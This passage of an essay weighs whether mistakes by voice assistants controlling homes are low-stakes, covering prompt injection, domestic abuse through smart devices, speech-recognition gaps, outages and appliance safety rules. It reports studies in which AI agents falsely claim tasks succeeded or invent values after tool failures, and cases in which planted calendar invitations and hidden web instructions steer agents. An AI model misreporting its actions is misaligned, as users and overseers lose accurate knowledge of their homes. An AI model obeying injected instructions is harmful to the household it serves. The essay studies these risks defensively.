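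Both methods would also interrupt some legitimate requests. If someone says, "Turn the heating on early if I have a meeting before eight", the right action depends on what the calendar contains. The comparison would give two different results, and the assistant would have to ask. Asking seems worthwhile for a window or a lock, but less so for a lamp.

### Whether anyone attacks homes this way

A defender of the low-stakes view could reply that all of this comes from researchers attacking their own devices. In August 2025, Google's Andy Wen said that real cases of prompt injection were "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. This still seems true for home devices, since no confirmed case of a criminal operating someone's home through prompt injection appears to have become public by early December 2026. TechRepublic's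 *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the notification flaw.

Prompt injection is no longer confined to laboratories. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reported finding websites with hidden instructions meant to make AI agents approve a fraudulent advertisement, make payments or destroy data. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Finding an instruction on a website also doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. None of the aims listed in the report involved home devices.

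Google searched a large public archive of web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems and published the results in April 2026. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business or efforts to keep AI systems away from a site. The malicious ones were mostly crude, but their number rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects such attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

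However, these searches cover public websites, so they would not find an attack like the one in Tel Aviv, which used an invitation sent to one person's private calendar. Google could look for such invitations in its own systems, but the household might never suspect one. People who came home and found the shutters open would probably blame a faulty app or each other.

The lack of known cases is more convincing as evidence about motives. Most online criminals want money, and stolen e-mails can be worth a good deal, while opening the windows of a distant apartment earns nothing. Someone with a reason to interfere with a particular home is more likely to be a nearby burglar, a stalker or a former partner. There are far fewer of these people than online fraudsters, but they may know the address, the daily routine and when the house is empty.

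Someone who wanted only to cause disruption could send the same invitation to a thousand people with little more effort than sending it to one. A thousand boilers starting at once would mostly waste energy, but the low-stakes argument assumes that mistakes are scattered and unrelated, and these would not be. Burger King has already reached many homes at once with a single sentence, and Google took hours to respond.

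Households can reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant may read or control. For example, blocking its access to the calendar prevents a malicious invitation from making it operate the windows, and removing its control of the windows reduces the damage such an invitation can do. Few people are likely to do either, since a single assistant that handles both the calendar and the home is much of what Google is offering.

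## People who live with the assistant but do not control it

Even if an assistant ignored every outsider, the people in a home would not all have the same say over it. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* warns customers that once they connect a device, "anyone speaking to Alexa can operate those products". When several people share a home, the one who gives a command may not be the one who ends up cold or locked out. The low-stakes argument treats this open access as harmless because it assumes the household is a single user who gives the commands and lives with the results.

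### Three roles in one home

A voice command to a device involves an account holder, a person speaking and a person affected. The account holder connects the devices, chooses their settings and can usually operate them from an app, even from another city. The person speaking can be anyone the microphone picks up. The person affected is whoever is in the room when the heating goes off, or at the door when it stays locked.

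The premise works well for someone who lives alone, because that person usually fills all three roles, but less well for a larger family. Suppose a man sets up the assistant, and his son tells it to turn off the heating while the man's mother is asleep in the room that gets cold. She did not buy the assistant or give the command, and she may not know how to reverse it.

The person affected may not belong to the family. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) describes homes in Jordan where employers and heads of household decide which connected devices to install and how to use them. Domestic workers, especially migrant women, live with these devices, have limited legal protection, and depend on their employers for income. The moral argument for leaving private homes alone is that buyers have accepted the risks, but taking a job as a live-in housekeeper doesn't mean accepting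 those risks.

People without an account have some control if the assistant responds to anyone's voice. A guest who feels cold can ask for heat, but the account holder can turn it down again from the office. Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, says that whoever has the account can control all of a device's data and settings, and that people without access to the account have been at risk of abuse.

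### Lights, locks and thermostats as means of control

Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed three victims of partner abuse and 17 people who support such victims in the United States. The participants described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. Hidden trackers and hidden cameras came up most often, in 14 and 13 interviews. Six or seven participants (the paper lists one of them twice) described abusers who used devices in the home to flicker the lights, change the temperature or talk through a speaker.

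In one case, flickering lights kept the victim awake and temperature changes raised the energy bill. One abuser changed the code on a shared smart lock and shut the victim out of the house. Another disconnected the victim's devices to stop them from seeking help. SBS's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* recounts similar stories from more than 30 interviews by The New York Times, including one about a woman who kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there.

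Most of these are small device actions. Switching a bulb on and off is nearly harmless as a single command, but it becomes cruel when someone does it on purpose, night after night. The first premise of the low-stakes argument is about the stakes of each action separately, so it leaves out this kind of harm. Retraining, which Christiano relies on to correct mistakes in low-stakes settings, would not help, because the system is doing what its user wants.

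It is hard to say how common such abuse is. Refuge counted 967 referrals to its specialist team in the year to March 2026, up from 542 the year before, and the team rated 56 per cent of its referrals in 2025 as high risk. But the team also handles economic abuse, which 414 of the 967 people reported, and the charity does not give a separate figure for connected devices. Brodie, who leads training for the team, writes in *Lessons from the Frontline* that reports of misuse of these devices continue to grow, and mentions manipulated light bulbs and the covert use of smart assistants. Some of the increase may come from greater awareness, although 42 per cent of UK adults told Refuge they had heard nothing about abusers controlling people through such technology.

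*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) surveyed 175 shelter workers and counsellors in Germany. They estimated that roughly half of their female clients over a four-week period had faced abuse through technology. Most often, the abuser signed in to the woman's accounts or used her phone. The survey suggests that these simpler methods are much more common than abuse through heaters and lamps, but someone who can sign in to a partner's account can also operate whatever that account controls.

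### Correct commands from an authorised account

Suppose a man punishes his wife by telling the voice assistant to turn the heating down to 12 degrees every evening. The assistant recognises his words correctly, the account is genuine, and the heating company's server returns "SUCCESS". He would pass a voice check, and he would know the PIN because he chose it. A test that measures how often the assistant carries out its users' requests would count each of these commands as a success.

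While he lives there, this is not an action error, because he is entitled to set the heating. If he moves out and a court orders him to stay away, he loses that right, but the account may still work.

In Washington State, a man moved out after assaulting his wife, and in September 2021 a court barred him from contacting her. Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026) reports that two months later he allegedly connected to an Alexa device in the family home through Drop In, a feature that lets people listen and talk through a linked device. In November 2026, an appeals court upheld a five-year protection order against him. The court did not establish what he heard or how he still had access. Drop In doesn't operate locks or lamps, but an account that can still access the speaker can probably also access the devices connected to it.

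*Still unsafe* blames designers who assumed a "harmonious household". Being able to change the temperature instantly and silently from a distance is convenient for a couple who get on, but it also makes the heating useful to an abuser.

Abuse through smart devices also leaves victims with little proof. An advocate in the study by Stephenson and colleagues described a woman whose partner was harassing her through a smart thermostat. She could not prove he was responsible, and the advocate asked, "But who else has that control?" Many devices do not show which user changed a setting, and where a log exists, an abuser who shares the device can often delete it. *Smart Homes, Smart Harms* (Knittel, 2023) found that victims had to investigate the abuse themselves and mostly turned to friends and relatives for help, not to the police. A record that names the user and that no one in the household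 can erase would help victims more than better speech recognition.

Abusers mostly control thermostats and locks through apps, so removing voice control would change little for those devices. But a voice assistant brings the lights, locks and heating together under one account, and it adds a microphone. One abuser in the interviews learned from a smart speaker when the victim would be at the grocery store and confronted them there.

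### Unequal speech recognition

People can also lack control over an assistant because it does not recognize their speech. The person who installs it usually tries it out and, if it works for them, may assume it works for everyone else in the home.

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers in systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), which recounts their study, attributes such gaps mainly to training recordings that come disproportionately from white speakers of standard American English.

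*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found the gap again when it tested systems from four of the five companies on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Average error rates were 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African American speakers and 23 per cent for Chicano speakers. Amazon's system did best, with 7, 9 and 13 per cent. Its error rate for Chicano speakers was lower than Apple's for white speakers (14 per cent), but still almost twice its own rate for white speakers.

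In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of recordings. In each collection, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream American English. Because they chose the worst accent each time, these figures overstate the gap for a typical minority accent. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight collections, although many people expect larger models to close it. They also found that developers seldom check for such gaps, which is a likely cause. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered a range of accents.

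There is also evidence of progress. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), a medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, had an error rate of 11.8 per cent for speakers aged 46 to 65, compared with 2.8 per cent for a newer system built on a language model. Gaps between speakers of different first languages also narrowed. But larger models are not always better. With Indian-accented speakers, a large version of Whisper added words nobody had said at a rate of 9.62 per cent, compared with 1.53 per cent for the medium version. Added words are a particular problem for an assistant because they can turn a remark into a command.

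The differences are greatest for people whose health affects their speech. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Alexa. The word error rate averaged about 32 per cent for people with dementia and 12 per cent for people without cognitive impairment. That is about two wrong words, rather than fewer than one, in a six-word command such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light". The gap was especially wide for commands that control devices or media and nearly disappeared for reminders.

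Cohn and colleagues used two versions of Whisper that run on a laptop, so Amazon's system may do better. But the participants read from a script, and people with dementia are probably harder to understand when they have to find the words themselves. The researchers also had to leave out two participants with dementia who had trouble saying the wake word.

*Dysarthria* is a speech disorder in which damage to the nervous system weakens control of the muscles used for speaking. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on eight people with the disorder. The best services got 1 to 2 per cent of words wrong when the disorder was mild, but every service got more than half wrong when it was severe. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might have used context to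 fill in missing words, did no better than ordinary speech recognition on severe cases. Newer models may do better.

### What the gap means when the output is an action

Someone dictating a message can correct a misheard word before sending it. In a command, a misheard word may make no difference or may cause the wrong action. If the assistant misses "the" in "turn on the bedroom heater", no harm is done, but if it hears "bathroom" instead of "bedroom", it heats the wrong room. Word error rate counts each of these as one mistake, so it does not measure how often a person's requests lead to the wrong device action.

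People who are often misheard also have more trouble correcting a mistake, because they have to use the same speech recognition to do it. If an assistant misunderstands one request in 20, three attempts will all fail one time in 8,000. If it misunderstands every second request, they will all fail one time in eight. Both figures assume that each attempt is independent, but an assistant that has misheard someone is probably more likely to mishear them again, so the true figures are likely to be higher.

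When a request is unclear, assistants built on language models tend to guess what the speaker meant, whereas older assistants apologised and did nothing. Guessing helps people whose speech is transcribed almost correctly, but people whose speech is transcribed badly may get more wrong actions than before.

The failures also affect how people feel about the product and themselves. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Someone who expects to be misheard may stop using the assistant, which prevents wrong actions but takes away its benefits.

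### When voice control is the only way

For some people, those benefits are large. Alsayegh and Masood note that for many users with motor impairments, voice is the most practical or even the "sole" way to operate digital technology. A woman who cannot leave her bed can, by voice, unlock the door for her carer and turn on the heater before the carer arrives. A blind man can set a thermostat that has only a touchscreen. Cohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults preferred speaking to typing and people with dementia said that voice assistants helped them cope with loneliness.

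Voice control is most valuable to the people for whom its failures are most serious, because both depend on what the person would otherwise do. If they could walk to the wall switch instead, whether a command works makes a difference of ten seconds. If they would have to wait in the cold for a carer, it can make a difference of three hours.

The assistant may also recognise some of these people's speech least accurately, since conditions such as cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease can affect both movement and speech. *Design Recommendations Based on Speech Analysis for Disability-Friendly Interfaces* (2023) describes seven disabled people who controlled home equipment through Alexa. On average, it recognised 76 per cent of their commands, but it failed on every command from one participant with a speech impairment and on 46.8 per cent of those from another. If the average gives each participant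 equal weight, the rate for the other five was about 96 per cent. The overall average therefore describes hardly any of the participants, and seven people are too few for a general estimate.

On its safety page, Amazon tells users to check the device itself to confirm that it has carried out a request. That is sensible for someone who can walk to the front door and check the lock, but a person who needs voice control because they cannot reach or see the lock may be unable to do so.

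An assistant that unlocks the door nine times out of ten is much better than none for someone who could not otherwise open it. That is a good reason to provide it, but the failures still matter. The person may also have given up other help since getting the assistant. If a daughter stops her evening visits because her father can now turn on the heating himself, a failure on a freezing night may leave him worse off than if he had never had the assistant.

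Developers can narrow the gap by adapting speech recognition to one person. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cites Project Euphonia, which substantially reduced errors by training models on recordings of a single speaker. Cohn and colleagues suggest having users read a few phrases during set-up and offering a button as an alternative to the wake word. They also propose that carers listen to the recordings and correct the transcripts, as long as the user decides whether and when a carer may hear them. Without that condition, the feature would let someone else in the home listen in on the user.

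## Whether a mistake is noticed and undone in time

When a voice assistant turns on the wrong lamp, most people tell it so and try again. One command usually returns a device to its earlier state, and with a lamp there is nothing else to fix. But undoing an action does not always undo its results. For example, switching off a heater does not restore a curtain it has set on fire. The low-stakes argument assumes that other mistakes can be fixed as easily as turning on the wrong lamp.

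### A timing rule

An error is correctable only if someone can notice it and act before it does harm:

time to notice + time to act < time to harm

The time to act includes finding the right control and repeating the command if the assistant mishears it. The figures below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the rule.

| Mistake | Time to notice | Time to act | Time to harm | Correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
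| A lamp comes on in an empty room | 3 hours | 10 seconds | No real harm | Yes |
| The front door unlocks at 11 p.m. while the family is asleep | 8 hours | 10 seconds | 4 hours, if a burglar tries the handle at 3 a.m. | No |
| A hob heats an empty pan while someone is in the kitchen | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 10 minutes | Yes |
| The same hob, with everyone in the garden | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | No |
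| The headlights go off at speed on a dark road | 1 second | 5 seconds by voice | 3 seconds | No |

The driver notices the mistake faster than anyone else in the table but still cannot undo it in time, as in the Lynk & Co crash. If the driver could reach a switch in one second, noticing and undoing the mistake would take two seconds in total, and the driver would avoid the harm.

When a voice assistant unlocks a door by mistake, there is no fixed time by which someone must lock it again to prevent harm, because on most nights nobody tries the handle. Suppose the chance that a burglar tries it is one in 20,000 for each hour of the night. Leaving the door unlocked for eight hours then carries a risk of one in 2,500, while locking it again after 15 minutes cuts the risk to one in 80,000. A quick correction is therefore worthwhile, even though a burglar could still try the door before it is locked.

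Average times can also mislead. If a family notices the hob after one minute 19 times out of 20, and after two hours the other time, the average is about seven minutes. That is within the ten-minute limit, even though one mistake in 20 is noticed too late.

### Ovens that came on at night

To notice a mistake, someone has to be at home, awake and able to see or hear what has changed. A lamp or vacuum cleaner that turns on is easy to notice, but a thermostat makes no sound when its setting moves by five degrees, and neither does an alarm when it is cancelled.

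The June was a countertop oven that owners could start remotely from an app or through Alexa. In 2019, at least three heated up overnight, according to a report by The Verge reprinted on CodeProject. One came on at around 2:30 a.m. and broiled at 400 degrees Fahrenheit (about 200 Celsius) for hours. A security camera filmed it, but nobody was watching, and the owner found out when he woke up four hours later.

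Mic's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night* describes the other two cases. One owner had left potatoes in the oven and woke to find them burnt after hours at 425 degrees Fahrenheit. The other woke to a phone notification that her oven had finished preheating to 400 degrees. Such an alert arrives when the oven is already hot, and Fortune (2015) reported that the June could reach 350 degrees in four minutes. None of the three owners reported a fire.

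June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, blamed the incidents on user error, according to Engadget's *June promises to fix smart ovens that are preheating accidentally* (2019). He suggested that owners had left food inside or had accidentally pressed a button or given Alexa a command. Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize* reports that the company blamed the Alexa integration in one case and a possible tap in the app in another. "User error" seems the wrong name for the Alexa case. If the assistant mistook a stray remark for an order to preheat the oven, the mistake was the assistant's. A sleeping owner also seems unlikely to have given a spoken command at 2:30 a.m., although they could have tapped their phone in bed by accident.

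The company planned two changes, which Van Horn announced to owners on Facebook. The Spoon's *June to release software update to prevent accidental oven preheating* reports that a September update would let owners disable remote preheating, but the feature would stay on by default, so the update would protect only people who knew about the danger and changed the setting. Early the next year, the oven would also start turning off the heat after a while if its camera and door sensor detected no food inside. This second change would not have helped in the case of the potatoes, and a fire is more likely when food is left in the oven.

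Since March 2026, Google has let households create automations that start when a connected oven is running. A family could use one to send an alert to everyone's phone, so people who are out would notice sooner that the oven is on. The alert would be less useful to people asleep with their phones on silent.

### When the assistant says it has acted

A false report of success can keep a user from noticing a mistake, even when the user is awake and paying attention. In early September 2026, people who used Gemini on their smartwatches to control their homes found that it said it had carried out their requests when nothing had happened. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, reported complaints from dozens of Reddit users. Most had Google's Pixel Watch, but some had a Galaxy Watch or a OnePlus Watch. The first person to post about the fault said it affected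 all their connected devices, including the lights, air conditioning and vacuum cleaner.

The same requests worked from a phone or a smart speaker, and the Google Home app worked on the watch, so the devices were probably fine and the fault lay somewhere between Gemini on the watch and Google's home service. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (2026) describes an update Google made to Gemini for Home two days before McNeal's article, but nobody has shown that the update caused the fault. Horne's *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (2026) reports that by 18 September Google had said the fault was fixed.

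This fault is a nuisance with a lamp, because the person can see that the room is still dark, but it could be much more serious with a lock. Suppose a woman in bed asks her watch to lock the front door, and Gemini wrongly says that it has. If Gemini had reported an error, she would have gone downstairs to lock the door by hand. Instead she goes to sleep, and the mistake goes unnoticed all night rather than for a few seconds. If someone makes the same request on the way to the airport, the door might stay unlocked for a week.

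Horne reports a different fault that appeared in cars later that month. Gemini stopped obeying some drivers' smart-home commands, which had worked for months, and told them that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". A driver who hears this knows that the air conditioning at home is still off and can use another app or call a neighbour.

Gemini has also made the reverse mistake, displaying "Action failed" on some phones after successfully setting an alarm or timer, according to PhoneArena's *Why some Pixel and Android users are experiencing alarm/timer confusion*. Someone who believes the message and tries again may end up with two alarms. Repeating a command can do more damage when a device has a single button for on and off, because the second press reverses the first. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on household robots, therefore has its robot inspect the device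 again, rather than repeat the press, when the evidence is unclear.

### How often AI agents report success falsely

No one seems to have published a figure for how often home assistants falsely report success, but researchers have measured the problem in other AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of failures, 679 of which (10.3 per cent) concerned agents that misdescribed what they had done. AI companies also track the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims" and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6.

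In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks handled by agents from eight families of models. The agents failed 1,730 tasks. In 45 per cent of the failed airline tasks, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. The share was 47 per cent for shops, but only 3 per cent for a telecom company.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was solved. Similarly, a user at home may be able to see a lamp but not a lock. The comparison between the telecom tasks and the others is only suggestive because they also differ in other ways, and Advani calls for more tests before concluding that independent checking caused the difference.

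Advani also had other AI models judge from the records whether each task had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks. The models tended to rate a task as successful when the agent sounded confident. A company that uses AI to review its assistant's conversations would therefore probably miss many false success reports unless it also checked the devices themselves, for example to see whether the door was actually locked.

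A cautious user might ask whether the front door is locked, but the answer can be wrong in the same way. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances and sensor readings with a tool that never returned a usable answer. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an invented or unusable value as the answer, or gave a false reason for declining.

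When the tool reported an error, none of the responses were dishonest under the researchers' standard instructions. When the tool reported "ok" without a usable value, 3.5 per cent of responses were dishonest if its reply broke off early, 18.6 per cent if the information was out of date and 45.3 per cent if the value had been blacked out. A lock service that returns yesterday's status marked "ok" could therefore lead the assistant to say that an open door is locked.

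When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the lookup had worked, the overall rate fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. The model is now old, and the test covered looking things up, not operating devices. The added sentence also cannot help if a lock maker's service returns a plausible but false "locked", because nothing in the response indicates an error.

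### Checking the device before reporting

A more thorough solution is to check the device's state after each command. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, point out that a device may acknowledge a command without carrying it out, or carry it out without replying. Their system, developed at Huawei, keeps a description of each device that specifies what evidence proves an action has worked, and treats a task as complete only when it has that evidence. In simulations, it completed the task in all 14 test conditions where it was supposed to. In the household tests, it did not improperly repeat actions when evidence was missing.

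*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a check that only reads the device's state, so repeating it cannot change anything. The result can be true, false or unknown. "Unknown" matters because a device may take a moment to update its status. When the result is unknown, an assistant could say, "I sent the command, but the lock hasn't confirmed it", and the woman in bed would know to go and look.

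Such a check is limited to what the device's sensors can detect. Some smart locks can detect that the bolt has moved but not that the door is ajar. A smart plug can report that it is on without detecting whether the heater plugged into it is running.

### One fault in many homes

The low-stakes argument also depends on mistakes in different homes being unrelated. Suppose ten million homes each have a voice-controlled heater with a one in 10,000 chance of starting by mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, about 1,000 heaters start by mistake each day, and the number rarely exceeds 1,100.

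Now suppose the same risk comes from a single software fault that affects every home on one day in 10,000. The average is still 1,000 a day, but nothing happens for years, and then ten million heaters start at once. Each family's risk is the same, but the risk to fire services and the power grid is very different, because ten million heaters of two kilowatts each would draw 20 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. A real fault would probably reach only some of the homes, but the heaters in a twentieth of them would still draw one gigawatt.

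No known fault has come close to this. The known shared faults are milder, such as those Google Home users complained about in 2025. T3's *Google Home finally responds to users reporting glitches* mentions one user whose lights went off after they asked it to turn off the fan, and another whose music started in the wrong room and would not stop.

Outages are more common. They usually don't make a device start when it shouldn't, but they can leave people unable to correct a mistake. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services around the world, including Alexa speakers and Ring doorbell cameras, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). The Star's *How Amazon outage left smart homes not so smart after all* (2021) reported that a failure in December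 2021 left thousands of Americans without working fridges, robot vacuums and doorbells.

The 2025 outage began at about 3 a.m. on the US East Coast, when many owners of Eight Sleep's connected beds were asleep in them. The beds can heat or cool their users at temperatures from 55 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit (13 to 43 Celsius), according to Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage*. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds stayed at full heat, others got stuck in a sitting position, and one woman had to unplug hers.

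The beds had their own buttons, but these also needed an internet connection. *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* quotes a user who woke up too hot and "kept double-tapping like a maniac" to lower the temperature. The user had noticed the problem and knew which control to use, but it did nothing.

Owners normally adjusted these beds with an app or the buttons, not by voice. But a voice assistant that relies on remote servers has the same weakness, and Alexa failed in the same outage. Unplugging the bed was a good solution for someone who could get up and reach the plug, but a person who uses voice control because they cannot leave the bed would have had to wait for help.

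On 23 July 2026, Alexa had trouble connecting with Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and security cameras. The problems began at about 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, and the outage tracker Downdetector received more than 2,000 reports, according to *Amazon Alexa was down* (Younker, 2026). That figure counts complaints, so the number of affected homes could be much higher. Some Ring announcements on Alexa arrived late. A delay hardly matters when a parcel arrives, but it means residents take longer to notice someone at the back door.

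### One fix for many homes

Central control can spread a fault to many homes, but it also lets a software company correct the fault in all of them remotely. A badly wired heater, by contrast, stays dangerous until an electrician visits. Eight Sleep began sending out an "outage mode" within days of the failure, according to *Eight sleep smart bed aws outage overheating offline*. Google updates its home products every couple of weeks, and one release listed by Droid Life got better at filtering out accidental wake-ups for Gemini for Home users in general.

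Faults that affect many users are also easier to recognise. A person whose watch fails to turn off the lights may blame the Wi-Fi, but dozens of people with the same complaint can work out that the fault is Google's. A mistake that happens once in one home leaves much less to investigate.

The timing rule also applies when a company has to fix the mistake. Google took up to two weeks to fix the watch fault after it became public. That delay did little harm to people whose lights stayed on, but the fix would have come too late for anyone burgled in the meantime. This is why Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that little can go wrong before developers correct the system.

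Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few homes first. If an update makes one heater in 1,000 turn on by mistake, sending it to ten million homes with one heater each would turn on 10,000 heaters. Sending it to 1 per cent of those homes first would turn on 100, and the company could stop there if it heard about the problem in time, as it probably would. But an update that made the assistant falsely report that doors were locked could pass the same trial without any complaints, because most of the people affected would be asleep and believe their doors were locked.

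## Confirmations, PINs and limits built into appliances

The last premise of the low-stakes argument is that devices refuse dangerous commands by themselves, whoever or whatever sends them. If an oven blocks a dangerous command, a sleeping family doesn't need to wake up and correct it. The Lynk & Co Z20 did not block commands to turn off its headlights at speed until an update added that limit. Whether home devices block dangerous commands depends on what Google and Amazon require of products that work with their assistants, and on the safety standards for the appliances.

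### Which actions need a PIN

Google and Amazon both require a second check before certain actions. In Google's system, the device maker does the checking. If someone asks to unlock a door, the lock maker's service returns a "PIN needed" error. The assistant then asks the user for the PIN and resends the command with it, and the service unlocks the door only if the PIN is correct. A language model that misreads a request therefore cannot skip the check, although it could in principle reuse a PIN from earlier in the conversation.

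A yes-or-no confirmation is weaker than a PIN because the assistant sends the device maker only the user's agreement. If the assistant mishears the answer, as Alexa did in Portland, the maker's service cannot detect the mistake. Google advises against using yes-or-no confirmations for security devices.

Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* sets rules for the add-ons through which other companies' products work with Alexa. A voice code must have at least four digits. After three wrong attempts in a row, customers have to link their account again and create a new code. The product's maker may let customers opt out of using a code once they have set one up.

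| Action | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door or disarm an alarm | PIN | Voice code, with an optional opt-out |
| Open a garage door | PIN | The maker may require a voice code |
| Open a door, gate or window | PIN | No specific rule |
| Turn a camera on or off | PIN | No specific rule |
| Restart or update a router | PIN | No specific rule |
| Change an air conditioner's temperature in Japan | Spoken confirmation | No specific rule |
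| Turn on an oven or heater | No check required | No check required |

Most of these checks protect against intruders. Opening a window with Google's assistant requires a PIN, but heating an oven to 288 degrees Celsius, the maximum in Google's example, does not. Google's list of what requires a PIN also leaves out shutters, which reportedly moved in the Gemini calendar study.

Google requires a spoken confirmation only for Japanese air conditioners, the only item on its list that concerns temperature. Google doesn't give a reason, but it is presumably following a local rule. In its example, someone asks for heating, and the assistant checks that they want the air conditioner to heat to 28 degrees.

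Google lets makers go beyond the minimum by adding a PIN or confirmation to any device and varying it with the circumstances. For example, a lock could skip the PIN when the resident's electronic key fob is next to the door. An oven maker could ask for confirmation before every remote start, but Google doesn't require it.

### Ovens, plugs and lawnmowers

According to Google's *Smart Home Oven Guide*, "preheat the oven" can produce a plain "on" command. Google's sample messages for turning on an oven and turning on a lamp are identical except for the request's identification number. Any limit on the oven has to come from the maker's service or the oven itself.

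Makers can program such refusals. Google's *Smart Home Cook Trait Schema* lists errors that an appliance can return, for example when its door is open or the requested quantity is too large, so that the assistant can explain why nothing happened. But a list of possible errors doesn't oblige the maker to block anything.

Amazon's certification rules, last changed in August 2026, mention only one cooking appliance, the microwave, and do not mention space heaters. Ovens can still work with Alexa, as the June oven already did, but the rules contain no special requirements for them. For smart plugs, Amazon requires only that Alexa can turn them on and off.

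Amazon has stricter rules for robotic lawnmowers. They must detect obstacles and either steer around them or pause, and customers cannot include them in Alexa routines, which could start them automatically. Amazon could set similar rules for heaters, for example by certifying only those that shut themselves off and keeping them out of routines.

### What a bumped knob can do

Accidentally turning on an appliance can cause harm even when no voice assistant is involved. In August 2024, Samsung recalled about 1.12 million electric ranges (cookers with a hob and one or more ovens) because people and pets could turn them on by bumping into the front knobs.

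The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024) lists more than 300 reports of unintended activation since 2013. The ranges were involved in about 250 fires, at least 18 of which caused extensive damage. About 40 people reported injuries, eight of which needed medical attention, and pets died in seven of the fires.

Just over 300 reports about the Samsung ranges included some 250 fires. For similar LG ranges, CPSC's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* lists at least 86 reports and more than 28 fires, or about one fire for every three reports. Neither ratio shows how often an accidental start leads to a fire, because people who notice a hot burner and turn it off probably seldom report it. But the Samsung total amounts to about one fire for every 4,500 ranges, which is a lot for a fault as simple as a knob that turns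 too easily.

A burner gets just as hot when a voice assistant turns it on, so these fires are good evidence of how severe such a mistake would be, but not of how often an assistant would make it.

Samsung offered range owners free knob locks or covers. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2022) describes a US rule that turning on a burner must take at least two operations, while turning it off may take only one. Samsung's ranges presumably already met this rule. Pushing a knob and turning it count as two operations, but a large dog may do both in one jump. In March 2026, a working group on range knobs was still discussing a possible test for accidental activation, according to CPSC's *Independent/Joint Task Group on Range Knobs* (2026).

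### Attended and unattended cooking

UL 858 is the US safety standard for household electric ranges, and makers follow it to obtain a certification mark. The first rules for ranges that can connect to other devices took effect in July 2016, according to *SUN*, a notice from Intertek, which tests appliances.

The standard distinguishes attended cooking, which people normally watch, from unattended cooking. Using a hob or broiling with the oven door open is attended, while baking, steaming and broiling with the door closed are usually unattended. Ranges may accept remote commands only for unattended cooking, though a later exception covers some induction hobs. A spoken request that reaches the range over a network presumably counts as remote even if the speaker is standing in front of the range.

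The conditions for ovens come from a 2017 revision, which Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) sets out:

1. Someone has to enable remote operation at the oven itself, for example by pressing a button.
2. After that, people can start the oven remotely as often as they like, even if someone has opened the door or used the oven by hand in the meantime.
3. Before a remote self-cleaning cycle, someone has to select both self-cleaning and remote mode at the oven, and the door has to lock.
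4. Remote commands must not disable or alter the oven's protective functions, such as its temperature limit.

The earlier rules appear to have been much stricter. Under one option, the user could program the oven remotely but then had to press a start button on it within ten minutes. Under the other, remote mode worked only while the door stayed closed, and opening it cancelled the planned cooking.

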